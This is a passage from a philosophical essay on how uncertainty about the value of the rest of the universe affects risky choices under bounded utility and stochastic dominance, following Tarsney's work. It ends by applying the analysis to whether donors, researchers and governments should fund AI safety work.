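which is the exponential function with k = M. The actual proposal is gentler. MacAskill, in *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, says that an exact copy of a life adds almost as much as the original did. If lives are spread evenly over the kinds, the total then takes its shape from the saturation function for each kind, and the informal statement of the view requires only that this function be concave and bounded. Someone who accepts the view for the sake of variety still has to choose among the rows of the table.

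On this view, the contents of the background also matter. A thousand alien civilizations with nothing in common with humanity would not change the value of humanity's future, but a thousand civilizations much like ours could lower it by producing the same kinds of experience first. One reader objected that an infinite, sufficiently varied universe would already contain every kind of experience infinitely many times, so nothing anyone did could add value. For the universe as a whole to make this agent nearly risk-neutral, it would have to contain many lives like ours, but not so many that they left no new kinds of experience to add.

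### An even chance of an empty universe

Even with the most favorable shape in the table, a large expected background isn't enough. Go back to v/(v + k) with k at 10¹⁰, and suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that b is 0 and that b is 10²⁰. Securing the long future adds almost 1 unit of utility if the universe is empty and 10⁻¹³ if it is crowded. Saving one life adds 10⁻¹⁰ if it is empty and 10⁻³⁰ if it is crowded. The long shot wins if

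p × (½ × 1 + ½ × 10⁻¹³) > ½ × 10⁻¹⁰ + ½ × 10⁻³⁰

The terms for the crowded universe are negligible on both sides of the inequality, and the factors of one half cancel. This leaves p > 10⁻¹⁰, the threshold for a universe known to be empty. The expected background is 5 × 10¹⁹ lives. If she had known that b was exactly that amount, her threshold would have been 1.002 × 10⁻¹⁷, about ten million times lower.

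The possibility of an empty universe dominates her decision, even though she doesn't think it especially likely, because her actions there make far more difference to her utility. The utility function is (1 + b/k)² times steeper in the empty case, or about 10²⁰ times here, so the crowded case dominates only if the odds against an empty universe are longer than about 10²⁰ to 1.

| Chance that the universe is empty | What a gain of 10¹⁷ lives counts as | Smallest probability that beats saving one life |
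|---|---|---|
| ½ | 10¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 10¹² | 10⁻¹² |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 10⁻²³ | 9.98 × 10¹⁶ | 1.002 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 0 | 9.99 × 10¹⁶ | 1.001 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

The more aliens there are in the crowded case, the more unlikely the empty universe must be before the agent can ignore it. If the crowded case held 10³⁰ lives instead of 10²⁰, she would need odds of 10⁴⁰ to one against the empty universe.

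Tarsney and Thomas say that their limit results require certainty that the background population is large enough. Under that condition, a theory such as average utilitarianism will agree with its additive counterpart about risky choices. Their example of trading present welfare against the risk of catastrophe shows how much certainty matters. If the average utilitarian thinks backgrounds of 10¹³ and 10²⁰ lives are equally likely, her exchange rate is about 4,005, which is almost the same as for the smaller background alone and far below the 20 million for the larger.

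Miles Kimball's *Standard Risk Aversion* shows that if people's absolute risk aversion and absolute prudence both fall as they get richer, any background risk that makes small losses more painful also makes every undesirable independent gamble more painful. Prudence is −U‴/U″, which measures how strongly uncertainty raises the average slope of the utility function. The running function meets both conditions, since its risk aversion is 2/(v + k) and its prudence is 3/(v + k). The loss of a single life is about 10¹⁹ times more painful when b has an even chance of being 0 or 10²⁰ than when b is known to be 5 × 10¹⁹. Uncertainty about the background therefore makes this agent far more cautious, whereas the smooth, wide uncertainty in Tarsney's theorems limits how cautious anyone can be.

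If k is 10²⁰ and everything else stays the same, securing the long future adds about 0.0010 in the empty universe and 0.00025 in the crowded one. Saving a life adds 10⁻²⁰ and 2.5 × 10⁻²¹. The empty case still counts for more, but only by a factor of four, and in both cases the long future is worth almost 10¹⁷ times as much as one life. Averaged over the two cases, it is worth 9.991 × 10¹⁶ lives, which is 0.09% less than 10¹⁷.

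With a bound this high, the agent doesn't need to rely on aliens for background value. Under the running function, a gain of x always counts as at least x/(1 + x/k) lives, whatever she believes about b, as long as b can't be negative and doesn't depend on x. If k is 99 times x, curvature never reduces the gain's value by more than 1%. Raising k from 10¹⁰ to 10²⁰ therefore lets the gain count almost in full, which an expected background of 5 × 10¹⁹ lives failed to do.

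One participant in the forum thread writes that "bounded doesn't mean small". If all the welfare of ancient Egypt counted as one point of utility, the ceiling could still be above 10¹⁰⁰. MacAskill replied to Mogensen that common-sense intuitions support a much lower ceiling. Whether a bound is too low depends on the size of the future being valued. A bound that puts the solar-system eutopia halfway to the ceiling, with k at 5 × 10¹⁸, is high enough for the smaller future of 10¹⁷ lives, whose value it reduces by only 2% in an empty universe. It is too low for Bostrom's 10⁵² lives, which it would count as 5 × 10¹⁸.

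### When our influence depends on the background

So far the size of the gain has been the same in both universes. Suppose instead that it varies. Write B for the uncertain background and X for the uncertain gain. If X is always small compared with 1/A(B), the expected gain in utility is approximately E[U′(B)X]. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

E[U(B + X) − U(B)] ≈ E[U′(B)] × E[X] + Cov(U′(B), X)

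A risk-neutral agent needs only E[X] to evaluate an act. For the bounded agent, the second term raises the value of an act that does more good when there is little other value in the world, because U′ is high then. Similarly, investors pay extra for insurance because it pays out when they are short of money.

Suppose k is still 10²⁰ and the universe is equally likely to be empty (b = 0) or crowded (b = 10²⁰). An act that saves 100 lives only if the universe is empty is worth as much to the agent as saving 80 lives for sure, while an act that saves 100 only if it is crowded is worth as much as saving 20. Yet each saves 50 lives in expectation, the same as an act that saves 50 in either case. In Beckstead and Thomas's example, people whose history books may have been faked are in this position, and it leads them to concentrate on the scenario in which the past was empty.

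Humanity's prospects could plausibly vary with the background in ways that either strengthen or weaken the case for trying to secure a long future. If the universe is crowded, neighbors may claim galaxies that humanity would otherwise have settled, so the long future is larger when b is small, which raises its value to the bounded agent. But the universe might be empty because civilizations tend to destroy themselves, in which case efforts to secure a long future would be least likely to succeed where success would count most. This concern doesn't apply if the universe is empty because life hardly ever begins.

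The most damaging possibility is that humanity's future will be good only if other civilizations' futures are good too. Whatever makes lives good or bad in other advanced civilizations might do the same in ours. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a thousand other civilizations certainly exist, and that there is a 50% chance that they and humanity's long future are all worth 10¹⁷ lives each and a 50% chance that they are all worth nothing.

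The long future now adds value only when b is already 10²⁰. With k at 10²⁰, it counts as 2 × 10¹⁶ lives, or 40% of its expected size. With k at 10¹⁰, the small-change formula no longer applies. An exact calculation shows that guaranteeing the long future adds 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ in expected utility, while saving one life adds 5 × 10⁻¹¹. The agent would therefore save one person rather than guarantee the long future, even though that future is worth 5 × 10¹⁶ lives in expectation.

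### How likely an empty universe is

A bounded agent with a low k needs to know the chance that there are hardly any civilizations as well as the average number, because the average can be large even when that chance is high.

Suppose the rate at which civilizations arise is somewhere between one per galaxy and one per 10²⁰ galaxies, with each tenfold range equally likely. The average rate is then about one per 46 galaxies. The observable universe contains roughly 400 billion galaxies, so the expected number of civilizations is nearly nine billion. But there is a 42% chance that the rate is below one per 400 billion galaxies, which is too low to expect even one civilization.

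Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord made this point with realistic inputs in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018). Researchers usually estimate the number of civilizations with the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the share of stars with planets and the chance that life begins on a suitable planet. Multiplying a best guess for each factor can produce a confident prediction of many civilizations. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord replaced the guesses with ranges that reflect how little scientists know, especially about the origin of life. They put the chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe at between 39% and 85%, depending on how they set the ranges.

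A defender of the vast-universe view can reply that we should consider the whole universe, not only the observable part. Tarsney and Thomas report that the whole must be at least 7.7 times as large as the observable part, since no positive curvature of space has been detected, and that its size has no known upper limit. They quote the physicist Brian Greene as saying that many models of cosmic inflation imply that the region within humanity's reach is a far smaller share of the cosmos than a grain of sand is of the Earth. In a universe that size, even a very rare event is likely to have happened many times.

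The reply makes an empty universe less likely, but with k at 10¹⁰ the agent needs odds of 10²⁰ to one against it. If the universe were only the minimum size, about 154 times the part humanity could ever reach, each region as large as that part would need about a 26% chance of containing at least one civilization. If the universe were far larger, a much smaller chance would be enough. The agent would still have to be almost certain that the universe is that large or that life is that common, and nothing in cosmology or biology supports a credence of only 10⁻²⁰ that neither is true.

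An infinite universe doesn't help her either. If b is infinite and positive, she is indifferent between all her options, so her choice depends entirely on the finite universes she thinks possible, and mostly on the emptiest of them. Tarsney and Thomas's suggestion of applying the limiting theory to infinite populations would let the infinite case count. But she would have to decide how much a life in an infinite universe counts compared with a life in a finite one, and the only weight she can get from the bounded function is zero.

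Some philosophers think that a person's own existence is evidence for a populous universe, because such a universe offers more chances to exist. The simplest version of this idea, the self-indication assumption, raises credence in each possible universe in proportion to the number of observers in it. If the crowded universe contains 10²⁰ lives and the empty one only the 10¹¹ humans born so far, even odds become a billion to one against the empty universe. This shift is still too small, by a factor of about 10¹¹, to offset the extra weight of the empty case. The shift grows in proportion to b, while the extra weight grows with the square of b, so the gap widens as the crowded universe becomes more populous.

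The better reply is to defend a higher bound. The purpose of a bound is to limit the value of infinite games and limitless promises, and a k of 10²⁰ or 10⁶⁰ does this as surely as a k of 10¹⁰. When k is far above x, the agent is nearly risk-neutral about securing x, whether or not the universe contains anyone else. For a future of 10⁵² lives, k would need to be about 10⁵⁴. The agent would then give up a solar-system eutopia for a very small chance of that future, even in an otherwise empty universe.

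## Whether our real uncertainty has the form that dominance needs

An agent who can't defend a high bound on her utility function still has to take the long shot if it is dominant, because a dominant option is better under every increasing utility function. Whether it is dominant depends on her beliefs about the background value. Most of the examples so far assumed that those beliefs follow a wide Laplace distribution, which is easy to work with. Tarsney has to show that people's actual uncertainty about the rest of the universe is similar enough for the long shot to be dominant.

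### Why very bad worlds must be possible

Suppose the prize x is enormous, and pick any level t of total value. Of the backgrounds that leave the world short of t, the long shot lifts a share p past it, while the safe bet lifts only those that fall short by s lives or less. For a Laplace background, the safe bet lifts a share of about s/ρ at every level below the center, so the long shot does better everywhere if p is larger than s/ρ. For a normal background with standard deviation σ, the safe bet lifts a share of roughly s × d/σ² at a distance d below the center. This share grows with d, so it exceeds any p far enough below the center.

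How much this matters depends on the agent. If σ is 10¹³ lives and the choice is between a one in a trillion chance of the long future and saving one life for sure, dominance fails only at levels about ten standard deviations below the center. The chance of a world that bad is about 2 in 10²³. An agent who cares about almost nothing except worlds that bad may save the life. But if the background is centered on zero, an agent with the running function (k = 10¹⁰, mirrored below zero to cover bad worlds) takes the long shot whenever p, the chance of the long future, is above about 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. So with a normal background, only very unusual agents may choose the sure life.

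The exponential utility function 1 − e^(−v/k) gives a quick proof that a normal background always leaves some agents free to refuse the long shot. For any long shot short of certainty, a small enough k makes an agent with this function prefer the safe bet. An independent background doesn't change her ranking as long as her expected utility is finite, which it always is with a normal background. Mu and colleagues explain why such agents don't contradict their theorem about heavy tails. With a Laplace background whose scale ρ is at least as large as k, very bad background outcomes make her expected utility minus infinity whichever option she picks, so it no longer ranks the options.

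The lower tail must also be unbounded. Suppose an agent is certain that the rest of the universe is worth at least zero, perhaps because she thinks no life can be worse than nothing. The safe bet then guarantees a total of at least s and the long shot doesn't, so the long shot can't be dominant however spread out the background value is. The upper tail matters much less when one option is a sure thing, because the test then depends only on how steeply the density rises. Mu and colleagues note that the background value could even have a maximum in this case. When both options are risky, their result requires heavy tails on both sides.

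A floor on what the agent cares about has the opposite effect. Mu and colleagues show that the tails don't matter for people with limited liability, who can't lose more once their wealth hits a fixed minimum. If an agent regarded all worlds more than 10²⁰ lives below the center as equally bad, a normally distributed background with a standard deviation of about 10¹⁶ would make the one-in-a-trillion long shot dominant. But she would have to believe that it doesn't matter if a world already below that floor gets worse.

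### The evidence for heavy tails

Tarsney first argues that thin tails require more confidence than anyone has. If the proportional slope of the density has no upper limit, then somewhere in the tail the agent must think one total vastly more likely than another that differs by a single life. He compares a universe worth between −18,946,867,974,834 and −18,946,867,974,835 units with one worth a unit less. No evidence favors either, and if anything, people should find it harder to distinguish between neighboring totals as the totals get more extreme.

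That seems right, but a wide normal distribution violates it only at totals too extreme for anyone to think about. With a standard deviation of 10¹³ lives, neighboring totals don't differ in probability by a factor of two until about 7 × 10²⁵ lives below the center, or seven trillion standard deviations. We can therefore hardly use intuitions about neighboring totals to distinguish such a distribution from a heavy-tailed one.

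Cosmology offers more definite support. If the universe is finite and has the simplest topology, it curves back on itself, and its volume is proportional to Ω^(−3/2), where Ω measures the curvature. The cosmologists Mihran Vardanyan, Roberto Trotta and Joseph Silk suggested a prior, meaning a distribution to hold before looking at the data, on which every value of Ω between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A volume above V requires Ω to be below some multiple of V^(−2/3), so

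Pr(volume > V) ∝ V^(−2/3)

A universe of size at least 1,000V is only a hundred times less likely than one of size at least V. Observations rule out small universes, but they can't distinguish between values of Ω below about 10⁻⁴, so they don't change the shape of this tail.

To get from the universe's volume to its value, Tarsney assumes that larger universes aren't much more sparsely populated and that average welfare could be positive or negative. He calls the second assumption unassailable, and his argument depends heavily on it, because someone who is sure that lives elsewhere are good on balance gets a heavy upper tail from cosmology but no lower tail.

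This tail is so heavy that the expected volume is infinite. If average welfare could have either sign, the expected value of the whole universe is undefined. Dominance doesn't require that expectation to exist, but the foreground may also lack an expected value. Wilkinson, in *The unexpected value of the future*, argues that our evidence supports a distribution resembling a Cauchy, which has no expected value, and that existing extensions of expected value theory can't evaluate it. Tarsney's theorems don't cover such options, because they assume that each option has finitely many possible foreground outcomes.

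His remaining argument is the simplest and, I would say, hardest to resist.

An agent who is unsure which distribution is right should average over the candidates, and far enough into the tails, nearly all of the average comes from the candidate with the heaviest tails. Even a tiny credence in a Laplace distribution is therefore enough to give the average the tails that dominance needs. If she is 99.9999% sure of a normal distribution and gives the rest of her credence to a Laplace with ρ equal to σ, the exponential size of her background rises from zero to about 0.18σ. Her threshold s/S is then only about 5.5 times what it would be if she were sure of the Laplace.

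### A sharp peak in the middle

Averaging over candidate distributions is also a problem, because a modest credence in a very narrow distribution gives the average a sharp peak. The minimum threshold depends on the most probable interval of length s. Tarsney's approximation of it, s/IQR, fails if the density in that interval is far above the average density over the middle half of the distribution.

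In the extreme case of an even chance of an empty or a crowded universe, the long shot never dominates saving one life, even though the IQR of 10²⁰ lives suggests a tiny threshold. Saving one life guarantees a total of at least 1, while the long shot reaches 1 with a probability of only ½ + p/2. Mu and colleagues prove that if a background makes every favorable gamble up to some level of riskiness dominant, it must have a density, so no exact value can have positive probability.

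Even a small lump of probability on a single value of b can prevent dominance. Suppose an agent gives one chance in a million to the hypothesis that no mind beyond her influence has ever existed, which would make b exactly zero. Suppose also that the rest of her distribution is centered on zero, and that the value of the long future is far larger than its spread. Then the long shot can't dominate unless p is above about two in a million, however wide that spread is.

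Ignorance about the past can smooth such lumps. Write b as E + D, where E is the value of past life on Earth and D is the value elsewhere, and suppose that the two are independent. The density of b is then an average of shifted copies of E's density:

g(b) = Σ Pr(D = d) × g_E(b − d)

An average can't exceed the largest of its terms, so the peak of g is no higher than the peak of g_E. Likewise, if g_E′ is never more than g_E/S, then g′ is never more than g/S. So an agent who thinks D is either 0 or 10²⁰ has a background at least as smooth as her uncertainty about E.

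That uncertainty is considerable. Even estimates of today's mammal population span several orders of magnitude, and we know little about the welfare of past animals or about life elsewhere. Tarsney therefore concludes that the IQR of the background value must be at least around 10⁹ lives, and perhaps much larger. Uncertainty about past human lives alone could be that large. About 10¹¹ people have lived, so if we are unsure of their average welfare by a hundredth of the value of a good life, we are unsure of the total by 10⁹ good lives.

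A Laplace background with an IQR of 10⁹ gives a threshold of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ for one sure life. The threshold is much lower only if the agent has a wider distribution for the past or is very uncertain about other civilizations, and the chance that there are none limits how much the latter can lower it. In the table, b has the Laplace distribution with an IQR of 10⁹ if Earth holds all the value there is, and one with ρ = 10²⁰ otherwise. Both are centered on zero, and the prize is 10¹⁷ lives.

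| Chance that Earth holds all the value | Long shot dominates above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻¹ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻³ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 0 | 1.0005 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

If the agent thinks there is a one in ten chance that Earth holds all the value, the IQR of the whole distribution is about 10²⁰, but the threshold is practically the same as if she were certain that Earth holds all of it. That chance has to be below about 7 in ten million for a one-in-a-trillion long shot to be dominant. A wider distribution for the past lowers the threshold more dependably, because it does so whatever she believes about aliens. If past mammals amount to 10¹³ human equivalents, the low estimate from earlier, and their average welfare is uncertain by a tenth of a good life, the IQR is 10¹² and the threshold falls to about 1.4 × 10⁻¹².

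Tarsney also assumes that the agent has precise probabilities. Someone who thinks the evidence supports only a range of distributions might require the long shot to dominate under all of them. The most sharply peaked distribution would then set her threshold.

### When the same ignorance affects both sides

The theorems require the background value b to be independent of the foreground. But much of people's uncertainty about total value concerns which minds are conscious and how much their welfare counts, and the answers affect both foreground and background. If minds on computers can have good lives, a long future full of them is worth more, and so are any civilizations of such minds elsewhere. An agent who treats all of this uncertainty as independent background will think more options are dominant than really are.

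Suppose she thinks it equally likely that such minds matter and that they don't. If they matter, the long future is worth 10¹⁷ lives and b has a Laplace distribution centered on zero with ρ = 10²⁰. If they don't, the long future is worth nothing and ρ is only 10⁹. The hardest level for the long shot is near zero, where it has to satisfy

½ × p × 0.0005 > ½ × 1/(2 × 10⁹)

The left side is its contribution if computer minds matter, since b then has a 0.05% chance of being less than 10¹⁷ below zero. The right side is the safe bet's contribution if they don't. So p must exceed one in a million. If the value of the future and the spread of b were independent, with the same even odds for each, p would only have to exceed two in a billion. The correlation makes the threshold 500 times higher because the background is narrow exactly when the safe bet is the only option that does any good.

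The agent can find out how much of her background she can use by assuming one answer about minds and seeing what uncertainty remains. She will still be uncertain about events, such as how many creatures lived, how often they were hungry or sick, and whether other civilizations exist and how they fare. If the long shot dominates under every answer, it dominates overall, because each option's chance of reaching any given level is an average of its chances under the separate answers.

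If only humans count, the 10¹¹ past human lives still count. We are unsure how well they went partly because we are unsure what makes a life good, and the present choice shares that uncertainty. The rest is historical ignorance, which could still leave a spread of around 10⁹. The figure of 10¹² is less secure because it depends on mammals mattering. Fixing an answer also doesn't help when the long future is worthless under one of the answers, as in the example, because the long shot then can't dominate under that answer.

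The choice may also be evidence about the background. Some decision theorists think agents should consider what their acts indicate as well as what they cause. On that view, her taking the long shot may be evidence that similar agents elsewhere take theirs, so b is not independent of her choice. Tarsney leaves open which kind of probability to use, but he needs independence either way.

### Infinite universes

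Suppose an agent gives 45% credence to an infinitely good universe, 45% to an infinitely bad one and 10% to a finite one, in which her two options lead to total values of 10 and 11. Neither option has a defined expected value. Tarsney points out that the second option still dominates the first, because the infinite cases are equally likely under both. The agent can therefore decide as if the universe were finite. The long shot's threshold doesn't change however small her credence in a finite universe is, as long as it isn't zero.

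An infinite universe would more realistically contain infinite amounts of both good and bad, which leaves the total undefined. Tarsney suggests treating the undefined total as a special value that isn't comparable with any finite total, and gets the same result. But he calls this representation of infinite worlds "supremely unsatisfying". It implies that saving a life in such a universe doesn't make the world better. The dominance rule is also less secure here. In *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, Russell gives counterexamples to its usual formulation for infinite and incommensurable values, although he thinks the idea behind the rule is good.

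Tarsney and Thomas suggest comparing infinite worlds by the finite difference between them, which would let a saved life count as an improvement. But this method may be unable to compare two worlds with entirely different backgrounds, and the dominance argument needs those comparisons. In the Basic Gamble, a better chance of two extra lives in one possible universe has to make up for a worse chance in another. If the agent can't rank those universes, uncertainty about which one she is in creates no dominance, and she is as free to be cautious as she would be with no background.

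Tarsney concedes that whether his results extend to infinite universes depends on which theory of infinite value is correct, and that philosophers disagree about even the basics of such a theory. He adds that infinite universes are at least as serious a problem for expected value reasoning. This is a fair defense of dominance against expected value as a theory of rational choice, but it doesn't show that a cautious agent must take the long shot, because she wasn't maximizing expected value anyway.

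### If value is not a sum

Tarsney's theorems also assume that foreground and background value add up. This requires only that we can assign numbers to foregrounds and backgrounds so that the better outcome always has the higher sum. The main condition is that if one foreground is better than another against some background, it is better against every background. Prioritarianism satisfies this because it adds up priority-weighted welfare. Enough background uncertainty then pushes prioritarians toward maximizing expected priority-weighted welfare instead of the expected number of good lives.

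The agent may also care about keeping promises or being a good friend, provided that these considerations simply add to the value of the world. Tarsney notes that only the most extreme views weigh such ordinary considerations anywhere near as heavily as 10⁹ lives. The agent's uncertainty about background value would therefore still be wide compared with what is at stake in most of her choices.

Other theories, including the saturation view, violate the condition. Under average utilitarianism, uncertainty about the background can remove the reason to want a long future. Suppose the rest of the universe holds 10²⁰ lives whose average welfare is equally likely to be 0 or 2, and the long future would add 10¹⁷ lives at welfare 1. Those lives would raise the overall average by about 0.001 in the first case and lower it by the same amount in the second. Someone who maximizes expected average welfare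 would therefore have no reason to pursue that future, however likely she was to succeed. A large background makes average utilitarianism behave like an additive theory only if she knows the background's average welfare, which she doesn't here.

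## What follows for work on AI risk

GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that the most cost-effective program it has studied saves a life for about $3,500. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney asks what a donor should do if she could instead spend that money on reducing the risk of human extinction. His figures come from biosecurity and from extinction risk in general, but the same reasoning applies to AI.

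### What $3,500 buys

Tarsney starts with a 1% risk of extinction by 2100, the median forecast of a group of people with good records of prediction. He assumes that biotechnology accounts for a tenth of this risk. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimate that $250 billion of spending on biosecurity would remove at least a hundredth of that tenth, so the whole sum cuts the risk of extinction by

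0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵

If every dollar reduces the risk equally, $3,500 lowers it by 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. Benjamin Todd estimates, more optimistically, that $100 billion would lower the risk by one percentage point, so $3,500 would lower it by 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Humanity might survive and still have a disappointing future. Tarsney thinks that, if we survive the century, it would be too pessimistic to put our chance of realizing most of our potential below one in a hundred. Dividing both figures by 100 gives the long shot a probability between 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 3.5 × 10⁻¹². With 10¹⁷ lives at stake, the donor would save between 140 and 350,000 lives in expectation, compared with one life for certain.

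If the donor accepts only the dominance rule, the probability has to exceed about s/IQR. Tarsney puts the IQR of background value at 10¹⁴ life equivalents or more, because he counts past vertebrates and gives each at least one ten-thousandth of the weight of a human. The threshold is then 10⁻¹⁴, which lies between the two estimates. Even if she gives Todd's estimate only a one in a hundred chance of being correct, her probability is at least 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, so reducing extinction risk dominates saving the life.

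That is a thin margin. Uncertainty about past mammals supports an IQR of 10¹², and with that IQR she would need to give Todd's estimate about a 30% chance of being correct. With an IQR of 10⁹, even Todd's estimate falls short by a factor of nearly 300. If she thinks there is one chance in a thousand that her only background uncertainty concerns past humans, her threshold is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹², however many fish have lived. Tarsney thinks a careful analysis would very likely find the long shot dominant, which seems too confident on these inputs.

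A threshold also limits how cautious a person must be. At any moment, someone could be carrying a new pathogen that will end humanity if she passes it on. If survival is worth 10⁵² lives, maximizing expected value might require her to avoid restaurants forever and wear full protective equipment to work. Tarsney doubts that dominance requires this, since such sacrifices probably reduce the risk too little relative to what she would give up.

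### Three decisions about AI

For AI, the baseline risk is higher. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked AI experts for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 in which more than 10% of people die within five years. The median expert said 10% if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030 and 2% if it progresses slowly. In the rapid case, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15%.

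These figures don't measure existential risk directly. Humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its population, and it could lose control of its future to AI without mass deaths. How much a dollar reduces the risk is even less certain, so the inputs here are assumptions. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, and that $10 billion of good work would remove a hundredth of that risk. Each dollar then cuts the risk by 10⁻¹⁴, a tenth of what Todd's estimate implies for extinction risk as a whole. Suppose also, as Tarsney does at his most cautious, that survival has a 1% chance of leading to the future worth 10¹⁷ lives.

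The donor can again save one life for $3,500. A researcher can spend her career on AI safety, which is worth as much as $10 million of spending, or take another job and give away enough to save 100 lives. A government can put $10 billion into AI safety, or spend it on domestic safety measures that save one life per $10 million, for a total of 1,000 lives.

Expected value favors AI safety in all three cases. The table shows which other views agree, assuming survival has value only if it leads to the 10¹⁷ future. The bounded functions use k = 10¹⁰. The second row gives the smallest probability of the long future, per sure life given up, at which each view favors AI safety.

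| | Added probability per sure life | No background | Known background of 10²⁰ | Dominance, IQR of 10¹² | Bounded difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Donor | 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ | Disagrees | Agrees | Leaves it open | Disagrees |
| Career | 10⁻¹¹ | Disagrees | Agrees | Agrees | Disagrees |
| Government | 10⁻⁹ | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |

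The government does best because its alternative way of saving lives is so expensive, not because its program is large. If it could save lives abroad for $3,500 each, it would be in the same position as the donor. Spending a million times as much makes the probability a million times higher, but it also means giving up a million times as many lives that could have been saved for certain.

All these verdicts depend on guesses about effectiveness, and there is reason to expect those guesses to be too high. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, titotal (2026) explains that, because of the optimizer's curse, people who rank causes using estimates with random errors tend to overestimate the causes at the top, especially the most uncertain ones. If the probabilities in the table were 50,000 times too high, the donor would save only 0.7 lives in expectation by giving to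 AI safety, so even a risk-neutral donor should save the life. The researcher and the government would still do more good in expectation through AI safety, but dominance would no longer require either of them to choose it.

Tarsney points out that uncertainty can also raise an estimate. If a quantity is equally likely to be ten times larger or ten times smaller than someone's best guess, its average is about five times that guess. Averaging over this uncertainty is right, but it doesn't correct for the bias from choosing a cause because its estimate was high.

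### When survival is already likely

The table understates the value of survival to cautious agents, because it assigns survival no value in 99 cases out of 100, although most of those futures would contain a great many people.

Suppose survival is worth at least 10¹² lives, or ten billion people per century for a hundred centuries. This is roughly the average if humanity faces a 1% risk of extinction in every later century. Critics of longtermist calculations use this kind of steady risk to argue that surviving the present century is worth far fewer than 10¹⁷ lives. Risk-neutral agents can reply that even a 0.1% chance of the larger future is worth 10¹⁴ lives. This reply helps cautious agents less, but they also need it less, because with k at 10¹⁰, a future of 10¹² lives already provides 99% of the maximum utility.

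With this change, only the donor who bounds the difference she makes still disagrees with expected value in any of the three cases. Her gift has a 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of averting a catastrophe, which under her utility function is worth about a third as much as saving one life for certain. For the researcher, AI safety now comes out ahead ten to one under the same function. Her case for AI safety holds even without counting future generations. If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive today, her career in AI safety would save about 800 of today's eight billion people in expectation, compared with 100 in the other job.

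The donor with an IQR of 10¹² now has a dominant option too, because a future of 10¹² lives is small enough, relative to her uncertainty, to count for most of its expected value. Lower stakes make it easier for dominance to agree with expected value, as long as the expected value remains high.

The agent who bounds total value in an otherwise empty universe changes her mind for a different reason. Let q be the chance that humanity gets a future worth x without her help. If it doesn't, the world is worth nothing. One extra life then adds expected utility of about

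(1 − q)/k + q × k/(x + k)²

The first term comes from the world where the future is lost, and the second from the world where it goes well and utility is already close to its upper bound. Lowering the chance of catastrophe by p raises expected utility by p × x/(x + k), or nearly p, however likely survival already is.

Under the table's assumptions, q is about 1% and the threshold is close to 10⁻¹⁰. If survival is 99% likely and always leads to the 10¹² future, the threshold falls to about 10⁻¹². The donor's gift cuts the risk by 35 times this lower threshold, so she gives to AI safety.

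Tarsney makes this point about bounded agents who think extinction unlikely. They can even be more willing than risk-neutral agents to let someone die for a small expected gain in lives. With x at 10¹⁷ and a one in ten million chance of losing it, the bounded agent's threshold is about 10⁻¹⁷, the same as a risk-neutral agent's. If the chance is one in ten billion, her threshold is about 10⁻²⁰, so she would let someone die to gain a thousandth of a life in expectation.

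So people who adopt a bound to resist such arguments may find that the bound works only if they are pessimistic about the future. A bound on the difference they make is more reliable, since one life saved makes the same difference whether or not humanity survives.

Ignoring small probabilities doesn't help much either. Tarsney considers a rule that disregards the best and worst outcomes of each option, up to a total probability of, say, 0.01% at either end. A 1% risk of catastrophe is far above that limit, so work that lowers it to 0.9999% gets nearly full credit, even though the change is tiny. A rule that ignored small changes in probability would let the donor save the life, but Tarsney shows that such a rule leads to circular preferences.

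### Caution that counts against survival

In all these examples, the worst outcome is that the future is lost. Cautious people may also worry that humanity will survive but have a horrible future.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that this worry can outweigh the hope of a good future. He uses Buchak's theory, in which an agent gives extra weight to an option's worse outcomes, and a model with four possible futures.

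| Future | Happy life-years | Probability if nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 0.99 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 10⁻² |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁷ |

A donation lowers the chance of extinction by 10⁻⁵ and raises the chances of a long happy future, a mediocre one and a miserable one in proportion. In expectation, it adds about a billion happy life-years. Suppose the donor is moderately cautious, with a risk function that raises each probability to the power 1.5, so that she values a 50% chance of 100 units the same as about 35 units for certain. The extra chance of a long happy future then counts for about 4.8 million life-years and the extra chance of a mediocre one for 1.5 million, but the extra chance of misery counts for minus 15 million. With this risk function, she should refuse to donate,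 and would do better to fund a painless end to humanity.

Pettigrew also argues that a donor who isn't cautious herself should take account of the risk attitudes of the people her choice affects, most of whom are cautious. A utilitarian can reject that claim. She may also reject Buchak's theory, since much of its appeal comes from its fit with ordinary attitudes to risk, and most people would think it mad to end the world over a one in ten million chance of misery.

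Background uncertainty could also overturn the conclusion, because the theory obeys stochastic dominance. The donation's expected benefit is about a hundred times its expected harm. With a Laplace background, donating dominates doing nothing once ρ exceeds about 2 × 10¹⁸ happy life-years, or roughly 3 × 10¹⁶ lives of 80 years, which is far above Tarsney's estimate of 10¹⁴ lives. To reach that threshold, a donor would have to be very unsure how much value other civilizations contain.

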